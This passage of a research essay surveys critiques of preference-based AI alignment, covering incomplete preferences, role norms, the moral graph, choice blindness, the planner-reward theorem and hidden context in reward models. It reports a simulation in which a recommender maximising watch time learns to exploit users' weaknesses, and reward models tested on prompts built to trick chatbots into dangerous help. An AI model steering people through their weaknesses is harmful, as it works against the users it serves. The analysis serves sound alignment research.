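Choosing the numbers more carefully won't help, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher, while she neither prefers one of A and B nor considers them equally good. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem rules out such cases by assuming that a person can compare any two options.

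Two numbers per option can represent her preferences. For example, A could score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, A+ 9 and 3, and B 1 and 9. She would prefer one option to another when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. She would then prefer A+ to A, but B would be neither better nor worse than either of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, which make hard choices visible.

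A reward model would hide this one. If developers made her choose, she might pick A and B equally often, and the model would give them the same score. If A+ scored 0.1 higher, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that she picks it over B about 52.5% of the time. That prediction may be fairly accurate. But a system that maximises the score will favour A+ over B every time, and could steer her toward staying because of a preference she doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the same worry about systems that push people toward particular careers.

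Perhaps she doesn't know enough yet, and would rank the two countries if she could try living in both. That is often true, and it is hard to tell uncertainty from a real gap in her preferences. Li reports a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete. But Li connects the pattern with uncertainty, so the study only weakly supports the claim that some values have no common scale.

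A gap also seems to leave her open to exploitation, much like the stamp collector who pays to go round in a circle. Suppose she has A+ and someone offers her B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. If someone then offers her A in place of B, she may accept again, which leaves her back home without the better job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with an argument from the philosopher Elliott Thornley that she can avoid the loss by refusing any offer worse than something she has already turned down. Having given up A+, she won't take A. She has to remember her past options to follow this rule, but if she does, her incomplete preferences needn't leave her worse off.

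This argument still allows a single number to score options in narrow tasks. A reward model for summaries, for example, may be adequate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade quality against price when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they travel, but they object to using a single score to guide an assistant that helps with the whole of someone's life.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

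Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human choice in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each value that matters. She then commensurates these evaluations, that is, combines them into an overall ranking as far as she can. Finally, she decides what to do given that ranking.

Suppose a friend of the novelist is considering three replies, and evaluates them like this:

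| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the chapter | 2 | 9 |
| Point out politely that nothing happens | 8 | 6 |
| Call the chapter tedious | 9 | 1 |

The evaluations alone don't determine what to say. If the friend counts kindness three times as much as honesty, praise scores highest with 2 + 27 = 29 points, against 26 for the polite criticism and 12 for the harsh one. If the friend requires at least 7 for honesty and then picks the kindest reply left, they choose the polite criticism. If honesty always comes first and kindness only breaks ties, they choose the harsh criticism and call the chapter tedious.

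The method may depend on the situation. The same friend might put kindness first if the author were 90 and writing for her grandchildren, but insist on honesty if she were about to send the chapter to publishers. Some options may also stay unranked, as they did for the woman choosing between two countries.

A click records only the result of the last stage. Two people can both pick the polite criticism even though one weighs honesty against kindness and the other refuses to go below a minimum of honesty. Only the first will flatter someone if the flattery is kind enough.

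The model is meant to describe people, not to serve as a design for machines. People do not go through all three stages every time. For example, someone who always leaves the same tip may not be evaluating anything, though she can probably explain the habit's purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test whether a system built on the three stages would predict choices better than one that fits a utility function. They suggest that such a system could draw on language models for the rough meaning of words like "honest", because choices alone may not contain enough information.

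### The norms of a role

If preferences are only evidence, an AI needs some other target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider "do what is morally right" too abstract to build into an AI, and propose that an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its social role. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

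A good assistant would tell the woman about wages, visas and political arrests, but it wouldn't pretend to know which country was better for her. It would refuse to write the landlord's letter, because it also respects people outside the conversation. And it would remember that a person's values can matter more than her current request. *Positive Alignment* (2026) draws on this work to suggest that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

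Roles can differ even within one workplace. Li notes that nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and to speak up for them, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A company that pooled both groups' ratings could build a system that suits neither job.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, companies already train models on norms of this kind but misdescribe what they are doing. A contractor who compares two answers for helpfulness is judging how well each meets a standard, not reporting which one she would like to receive. She can assess a letter about somebody else's tax return without having any use for it, just as a dog show judge can pick the best poodle without wanting to own one. This is called a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats the point and adds that the data record judgments made at one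 time, so the model keeps to those judgments as its users and the world change.

This seems right about paid contractors who work from written guidelines, but less convincing for users who click a thumbs-up or vote for one of two anonymous replies, because nobody has given them a standard to apply. This point also makes the view less radical than it first appears. If the comparisons already contain judgments about helpfulness and honesty, they record more than taste, and a company could improve them considerably by asking better questions. They still wouldn't contain the contractor's reasons for thinking one answer met the standard and the other didn't.

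Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by the standards to negotiate them. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so adding up their preferences favours building it. But the question was only about enjoyment, and the authors who own the stories have a claim that doesn't depend on how many readers would like free copies. A fair agreement might give those authors a veto. Basing standards on such agreements is called contractualism. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it.

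People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that different groups can often run different systems without harming one another, and that designers can sometimes work out what people would agree to without an actual negotiation. Systems that seriously harm outsiders are more difficult, and for these they offer mainly the hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. They also make the fair point that their opponents face a harder task, because adding up everyone's preferences requires agreement on a scale for comparing all outcomes for all people.

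### Interviewing people about their values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) is the most developed attempt to collect the reasons behind preferences. It uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

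They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how an AI should respond. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it or asked about a time when they had lived by it. It wrote up the answers as a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. One item was whether the AI could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

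To compare the values, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from living by one value to living by another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

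The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A. Counting votes gives A and D one each. In a simplified version of PageRank, each value starts with one point and passes its total to the value that people judged wiser than it. B then has 1 point, A has 2, and D has 3, because the total D receives from A includes B's point.

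About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. When they saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% said theirs had been placed fairly. Participants also rated the process higher than two comparison groups rated a process of voting on one another's written statements.

It is less clear that the process found wiser values. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph can surface expertise. But only about 13 of the 60 had expressed that value, and the result covers only one value in one scenario.

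The stories are a bigger problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed partly because the story was persuasive. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and checking whether people still favoured the same direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may bias the results and that findings from Americans may not carry over to very different cultures. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study shows that people will endorse such a target, but not that a model can be made to follow it.

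Some of the agreement may also come from the definition of a value. The process treats "Abortion is murder" as a slogan and looks for something more personal behind it. But a participant who says this may mean literally that abortion kills a person. If her card describes the importance of wise mentors, she may sincerely endorse it and still find that it omits her main objection. People whose first answers were more ideological felt just as well represented as the others, which counts against this worry. However, the researchers asked whether the values expressed what participants cared about, not whether anything was missing.

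### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues generalise this work. They want "thick models of value", which record values in a structured form, along with what justifies them and how they relate to one another. Preferences don't have this structure, and neither do written principles such as those in a constitution. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, because the word "helpful" fits all three.

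They compare a thick model to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A model could restrict what counts as a value in several ways:

- by subject, for instance by excluding things that people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth;
- by its connection to real life, so that a norm counts only if a community actually practises or accepts it;
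- by its usefulness from many points of view, as honesty tends to be useful to different people at different times;
- by whether it improves on an earlier value, for example by showing when honesty should give way to tact.

Restrictions like these would help a system distinguish a user's wish for friendship from a compulsion to keep scrolling. They might also stop companies from replacing the user's desire for connection with a count of daily users, and then with advertising revenue. Edelman and colleagues want institutions as well as AI systems to use thick models. They propose, for example, an agency that negotiates collectively for thousands of people and pays the maker of an AI assistant according to how much the assistant improves their lives by their own standards.

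They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. The comparison with grammar is also a little generous, because excluding wealth is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and some people would reject it. A man who grew up poor may see being rich as part of a good life rather than a means to one. The restrictions may still be right, but people need to be able to challenge them.

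### Would a richer utility function be enough?

A preferentist might accept nearly everything said so far and build it into the utility function, which could include honesty, kindness and whether the traveller kept his promise to his neighbour. *Constructive Alignment* treats values as one layer of preferences, alongside short-term wants, practical goals and identity, and cites economic models that already include a person's identity in utility. If one number per outcome is not enough, multi-objective reinforcement learning can use several. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves mention this method as one way to carry out their three stages.

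This reply answers much of the criticism, but a function flexible enough to represent any reason can also represent absurd ones. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, or her only wish in life may be to buy exactly ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases fit both functions, and designers can't choose the sensible one without some idea of what people's reasons are like. Idealized preferences have the same problem, as Edelman and colleagues also point out.

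A preferentist who adds honesty as an ingredient, allows for gaps and explains the trade-offs has more or less built a model of values, and it matters little what we call it. Most developers don't build this, though. Smart and colleagues found that 87% of the papers they reviewed used some form of utility maximisation, although their sample leaned toward RLHF.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

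People may not know why they choose as they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist.

Wu tested this on the kind of task used to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page where they wrote the explanation displayed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They noticed the switch only 9% of the time. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate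 information".

The texts were unfamiliar and little depended on them, so people may know their own reasons better when something important is at stake. In earlier studies that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the questions were about their moral or political attitudes. Some of Wu's participants also gave explanations that matched their original answer, as though they half remembered it. Even so, many stated reasons are clearly invented. The results don't help preferentists either, since people who don't notice that their choice has been reversed can't have held it very firmly.

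Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that reasons can justify a choice even if they didn't cause it. If Anna says that honesty matters and then picks a flattering reply because she is tired, an assistant should perhaps go by what she said. People often hold one another to their stated reasons. But accepting this answer means giving up some of the original claim that values explain how people form their preferences. The assistant also can't accept every justification, or it would have to believe the participant who praised the false answer. A reason deserves more trust if the person keeps appealing to it in different cases, including when it is inconvenient.

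In interviews, it can also be hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Edelman and colleagues warn of this problem in long conversations with an AI. They are criticising systems that store values as plain text, but the moral graph has the same problem, because GPT-4 drafted the cards that participants approved.

### Who settles the norms?

People also have to choose the norms, and that choice may itself depend on preferences. The moral graph gains an arrow when a majority says yes, and a negotiation ends when each side prefers the deal to no deal. So the view can seem to replace preferences about answers with preferences about rules.

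A vote can express a judgment rather than a wish, as a radiologist's label does. For example, someone who likes to be flattered can still vote for a rule against flattery. But these judgments come from people, who can judge badly.

Kazeev and Phan argue that if the parties to a negotiation have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. This is one reason they prefer a fixed floor. Li raises the more practical concern that negotiation takes time, organisation and skill at putting one's values into words, so groups that already lack these could lose out again.

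Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that not every agreement counts. Suppose the leaders of a village agree that an AI should help keep the lower castes out of its school. Most readers will agree that the excluded families could reasonably reject this rule, whether or not anyone invited them to the meeting. But the leaders might insist that the families' objection is unreasonable, and counting votes wouldn't show that the leaders were wrong.

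## Can values be worked out from choices?

An AI has to find out what the person it is helping wants, no matter who sets its norms, and much of its evidence will be what that person does. Suppose a man buys a packet of cigarettes on his way home every evening. He may want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants, he may want to quit but give in every time, or he may stop at the shop out of habit and buy them without any aim.

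Each explanation has two parts. The reward is a set of numbers representing how much he wants each outcome, and the planner is the process, sensible or not, that turns those wants into actions.

| Explanation | Reward for buying | Reward for not buying | Planner | Prediction | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing smoker | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Buys | More cigarettes |
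| Failed quitter | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Buys | Help with quitting |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Buys, whatever the rewards are | Buys | Neither matters to him |

The failed quitter in the table is exaggerated, since he reliably picks what he wants less. But a man who gives in only to cravings, and has one every evening, would produce the same record of choices.

Watching the smoker for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. Based on ideas about smokers in general, an observer might start with a 50% probability that he smokes willingly, 30% that he has tried to quit and failed, and 20% that he smokes out of habit. Each purchase is certain under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged however many packets he buys.

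### The planner-reward theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They generously assume that the observer already knows how the world works and what the man would do in every possible situation. They call this full description of his behaviour his policy, π. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a pair (p, R) fits the man's behaviour if p(R) = π.

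For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, and a machine that picks one and acts on it could do a great deal of harm. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which it falls at least half as far short of the best possible conduct as the worst possible conduct does.

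When many theories fit their data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help here, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They start with the simplest pair that fits the man's choices, whatever it is, and turn it into an absurd one.

1. Run the planner on the reward, which gives the man's policy.
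2. Wrap that policy in a new planner that ignores its reward.
3. Attach a reward of zero for everything.

If each step adds at most 100 bits to the program, the new pair is at most 300 bits longer than the simplest one. It describes a man who acts as the real man does but wants nothing. Similar steps produce a man who always does exactly what he wants at that moment, and a man who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. In a talk on the theorem, Armstrong noted that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision we make is the best one available.

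A second result starts from the sensible explanation. If we reverse the sign of every number in its reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. But under this new explanation, the man wants the opposite of everything he wanted under the original.

These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the steps are short to write. They show that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated, and they support this with informal arguments. A full account of someone's mistakes needs a lot of detail. For example, hearing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts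 as a mistake, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding, despite centuries of trying.

The conjecture is open to a good objection. The sensible explanation is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces a man's behaviour may well work through his real aims and real mistakes. In that case the sensible explanation would be about as short as any other. Its mirror image would be about as short too, but small differences in length matter. On the usual way of turning program lengths into probabilities, each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation ten bits longer is roughly a thousand times less likely. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two is shorter, and the answer could change with the programming language, so program length is a poor basis for deciding whether to bring a man cigarettes or nicotine patches.

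This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones. The arbitrary zero point of a reward function, for example, never affects which option is best. Other ambiguities disappear when an observer sees someone act in varied environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that sufficiently different environments allow a machine to apply what it has learned in new ones, even if it never determines the whole reward function. But that kind of research assumes that the machine is learning from experts who choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't tell what the man wants even though it already knows what he would do in every environment.

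### Knowing which behaviour to drop

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 Atari games paper, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the "easy" version because data and computation are unlimited, yet he considers it still completely unsolved.

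In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a weak chess player loses in the same way he does. To help him win, a machine has to know which of his moves were mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". The machine can't learn this model just by predicting his moves more accurately, because accurate predictions don't show which behaviour he would want to change. A better theory of the brain might not help either. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success", which is not what anyone building an assistant is looking for.

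Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. If a driver on the way to the airport turns into a dead end, hardly anyone would conclude that he wanted to go there. People drive fairly well, and treating their errors as random noise is close enough to the truth. The same assumption probably does little harm when contractors compare two summaries. Christiano expects it to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company, where people's errors are systematic and the consequences spread widely.

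A machine with the wrong model of error can end up serving the error. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of each video, such as its genre and story, relate to what she enjoys. Another five, such as cliffhangers, are tricks that keep her watching. The chance that she watches to the end is

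P = exp(−(d² + t²))

where d is the distance between the video and her tastes, and t is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Her benefit is 10 − 100d², with zero standing for whatever else she would have done with the time.

A viewer finishes a good documentary (d² = 0.05, t² = 0.6) 52% of the time and gains 5. She finishes a trashier video (d² = 0.15, t² = 0.1) 78% of the time and loses 5. In the simulation, a system that had complete information about its users and chose videos to keep them watching got them to finish 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. One that chose the videos they would like best got them to finish 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. Systems that started with less information moved toward −2.4 as they learned from what people watched.

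The harm follows from how Gorman and Armstrong defined benefit, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but can't show how often real platforms do this. Its formula is also a simple example of the theorem. Tastes and weaknesses enter the formula in the same way, so swapping their labels wouldn't change any prediction about viewing. Even if the system learned all ten numbers for a user perfectly, only the researchers could say which five were her weaknesses.

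### What could fill the gap

People do work out one another's aims, and they often agree about what those aims are. A friend who sees the smoker curse himself as he lights up will conclude that he wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and see "no reason for despair". They infer that people must share assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people can't have got these from observation alone.

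The theorem does not prove that machines can never learn what people want, since all inference needs assumptions. Even in physics, a theory with no laws of nature could fit every observation ever made by writing the entire history of the universe into its starting conditions, and nobody thinks this refutes physics. But physicists can choose between most of their theories by testing predictions, whereas the explanations of the smoker all predict the same cigarette purchases and differ on what would be good for him. It is therefore worth asking what each proposed assumption adds and whether it is true.

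**Limited time and thought.** Resource rationality is the proposal that people pursue their aims sensibly but with limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building this into models of human choice, and write that it "may avoid" the problem that defeats a preference for simplicity. Running out of time makes people choose worse, but it wouldn't make anyone choose the worst option every time, so it becomes very unlikely that the man wants the reverse of everything he chooses.

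*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, presents a working system that can infer someone's goal even from a plan that fails. It can do this because it assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. For example, a hiker who walks up to a washed-out bridge presumably wanted to cross the river.

Resource rationality also gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. If the smoker buys cigarettes when he is exhausted but walks past the shop on days when he has had time to think, the model will lean toward the explanation that he wants to quit and is failing. It can draw this inference because it considers the conditions under which he made each choice, which a list of purchases leaves out. But it assumes that thinking brings people closer to what they want, and people can also use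 that time to rationalize a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt the version that explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, because it wrongly assumes that our goals are roughly evolution's.

**Assumptions about when people choose well.** Researchers can also explicitly assume how good someone's choices are. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They proved that what an observer can learn about her preferences depends on how her choices are assumed to improve.

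If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor picks shrinks toward zero, an observer can learn which genre suits her best by copying her. If each evening is worth between 0 and 1 point, and she loses 12 points over 100 evenings by experimenting instead of always watching her favourite, a system that recommends whatever she watched the night before would lose at most 13. But no method can be sure of learning how much she likes the other genres, because once she watches only thrillers, her choices are the same whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them.

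If her choices instead settle into the pattern of the Bradley-Terry formula and never become perfectly consistent, the observer can recover the strength of her preferences (apart from the arbitrary zero point) because she keeps making what the model counts as errors. The observer can't tell from real viewing records which assumption to make about a person who watches only thrillers, and the same problem arises with the smoker. If the observer assumes that people learn what suits them, the smoker's twentieth year of buying cigarettes becomes good evidence that he smokes willingly.

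Other researchers vary how reliable they assume choices to be. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for each piece of an annotator's feedback, though someone still has to decide which feedback to distrust. If the usual formula gives a fully attentive annotator a 73% chance of picking the better answer, cutting her assumed reliability to a fifth lowers that chance to 55%. Picking the worse answer is then hardly surprising, so it changes the reward model less.

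*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates what AI models want together with the errors they make when choosing, allowing for imprecision, repetition, short-sighted planning and lapses. The same method could apply to people. It shows the uncertainty in its results by reporting a range of explanations instead of one. But it works only because the researchers specify beforehand which kinds of error are possible and how likely they are.

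An observer can ask the smoker whether he wants to quit, but can learn from his answer only by assuming that what he says is usually sincere. Strictly speaking, his answer is more behaviour, and the theorem already covers it because a complete policy includes everything he would say.

Armstrong explored one such assumption in a 2017 post on regret, *Normative assumptions*. Someone has an even chance of getting a sword or an iPhone as a present. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. If expressions of regret are accurate, she prefers the sword. Even so, she may have wanted to lie about her preference and bungled the lie. But suppose she also repeatedly tries to get the sword, and her words keep matching her efforts. Favoring simple explanations now helps, because it is simpler to suppose that she likes swords than that she fails at wanting and at lying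 in perfectly coordinated ways.

Context makes some of this evidence unreliable. She might say she loves the iPhone when she doesn't, because her grandmother is watching her unwrap it. Developers could train a system to recognise insincere remarks, but they would need examples that people had labelled as insincere. Armstrong's companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, points out that these labels are themselves human statements about other statements.

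That post also discusses why everyone agrees that some behaviour is a mistake. If people offer less for a product after hearing a low random number, almost anyone would call this a bias. Their offers could fall by the same amount because the seller had insulted them on live television, but refusing to reward a public insult seems reasonable. People judge the random number irrelevant because it has nothing to do with anything they care about. An observer therefore needs some idea of what people care about to call the first case a bias, but that is what the observer was trying to find out.

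Speech still adds a great deal. The man's purchase shows only what he did, but he can judge it by saying "I wish I hadn't", and he can also judge choices he has yet to make. If he mentions his daughter's asthma, he also gives a reason that applies to far more than cigarettes. People do invent reasons, though, as Wu's participants did when they defended answers they had rejected.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last suggestion is to examine how a person arrives at a choice. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better cards. She makes the same move in both cases, but an observer who could read her reasoning like a computer program would see different steps. For a human Alice, the observer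 would need to know which brain activity represents "chance of winning", and identifying it also requires interpretation.

### When many people's choices go into one model

So far the difficulty has concerned one person, but a company that trains a reward model combines the choices of hundreds of people, who may judge by different standards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, which instructions she followed, or whether she was tired. The smoker's exhaustion is hidden context if the record contains only his purchases.

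A reward model trained in the standard way provably ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

Suppose a company collects comparisons of three answers to the question "How do I stop smoking?" Of 100 annotators, 60 judge by how useful an answer is, and 40 by how easy it is to read. The table shows how much each answer is worth to each group, assuming that one scale can measure both.

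| Answer | Worth to the 60 | Worth to the 40 | Average worth | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% |
| Short list of tips | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Pep talk | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 20% |

The plan is worth by far the most on average, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. But the list of tips wins 40% of its comparisons with the plan and all of its comparisons with the pep talk. Its average is therefore 70%, compared with 60% for the plan, so the reward model ranks the tips first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these data gives the tips a score of about 0.3, the plan 0 and the pep talk −1.2. The model would predict that 58% of people prefer the tips to the plan, although 60% chose the plan.

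One score per answer can't represent both groups, so the model learns a compromise that describes neither. Nobody likes the pep talk best, but including it changes the winner. Without it, the plan would win 60 to 40. The annotators who want useful answers could also get the result they want by lying. If they claimed to prefer the pep talk to the tips, the tips would win only 40% of their comparisons and the plan would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that real annotators may have this incentive.

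The comparisons also leave out how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. A reward model trained on their choices would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would save most users a little time but deprive a few of their best chance of paying for college. No algorithm can always work out from comparisons alone how answers rank by their average worth to users. An algorithm can do this if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, but differences in what people are judging don't work like that.

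People's inconsistency helps here too, because someone who cares only slightly will waver. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the damage is limited if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose worth runs from 0 to 1 and people choose the better of two options that differ by 0.1 about 73% of the time. With enough data, the Borda winner then has at least about a twenty-fifth of the best possible average worth. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) raised this guarantee to about a tenth. Even a tenth is a weak guarantee, though typical results could be much better than these worst cases.

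Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real training data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the dangerous answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the model trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%.

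Their remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people were judging by different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the combined model's failures to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method is useful, and it works even if nobody recorded which question the annotators were answering. But ranking by the low end in effect means that an answer some people find terrible should lose, which is sensible for instructions on making weapons but would be a bad rule for the grants if enough annotators disliked reading about them.

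### Situations nobody has faced

A machine could correctly infer what lay behind every choice a person ever made and still learn only a fraction of what she cares about. Most people, for example, don't want a scorpion in the bedroom but have never made a choice that shows it. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem, using "value" broadly for anything a person wants or prefers. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more unprecedented situations. Spotify can guess which new band someone will like from the habits of millions of similar listeners, but there is no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened.

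His solution is to infer some of a person's wants from her other wants. People know that a stranger wants to stay healthy, so they can be confident that she doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom. The worth of an outcome to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things she cares about.

Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 15% without a vaccination and 5% with one. Vaccination therefore cuts her expected loss from 15 to 5, so it is worth 10 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A machine can use her rating of flu to predict that she will get vaccinated. It can also work backwards from her vaccination to a guess about how she rates flu, and then predict that she will avoid a coughing colleague too.

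An ordinary utility function can record that Miriam wants to be vaccinated, but not that she wants to avoid the flu. A machine that treated vaccination as rewarding in itself might keep booking appointments for her after the flu had died out. This objection is easier to address than the broader complaint that rankings leave out reasons, because reasons of the form "A leads to B" fit easily into a model of cause and effect. Other reasons fit less well, since someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend may not expect it to lead to anything.

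De Font-Reaulx makes a good case that human wants are more predictable than a list of them would suggest. But the method extends wants that a machine has already identified, so any mistake in them carries over. It also depends on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes willingly, but only because he thinks it is harmless.

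### What would settle the question

Longer records of the same choices won't settle the question, but experiments that change what a person experiences might settle parts of it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied someone who learns by trial and error while an observer sees only what he picks. Say he eats at a café where half the meals are good, but remembers four in ten of the bad ones as good. He will think that 70% of the meals are good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Now suppose an unbiased customer eats at a café where 70% of the meals really are good. If the two start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their visits will follow exactly the same pattern, so an observer can't tell them apart however long he watches.

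An observer can detect some biases by changing what a person experiences. A customer with confirmation bias discounts bad meals more heavily the surer he is that the café is good. If the kitchen deliberately serves him a long run of bad meals, he keeps coming, while an unbiased customer leaves. Biechy and colleagues proved that if he is confident enough to begin with, a long enough run can reveal his bias with as little chance of error as the observer likes. But the test can't detect the bias of a customer who never mistakes a bad meal for a good one but fails to notice some of the good ones, because he reacts to the bad run just as an unbiased customer does.

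The experiment works because both customers want good meals and learn by a known rule, so the observer only has to decide between two candidates. Without those assumptions, the theorem applies again, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the man would react to a run of bad meals. Interventions are therefore very useful for testing particular theories of error against each other, but the list of theories has to come from somewhere else.

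Researchers could test the assumptions on people whose aims they already know. They could pay participants to pursue a secret goal, tire or hurry them until they make mistakes, and see which method correctly infers the goal from their behaviour. If resource rationality did this reliably, researchers could place some trust in it when people make similar mistakes outside the laboratory. For pooled data, companies could start by recording which standard each annotator applied and how strongly they felt.

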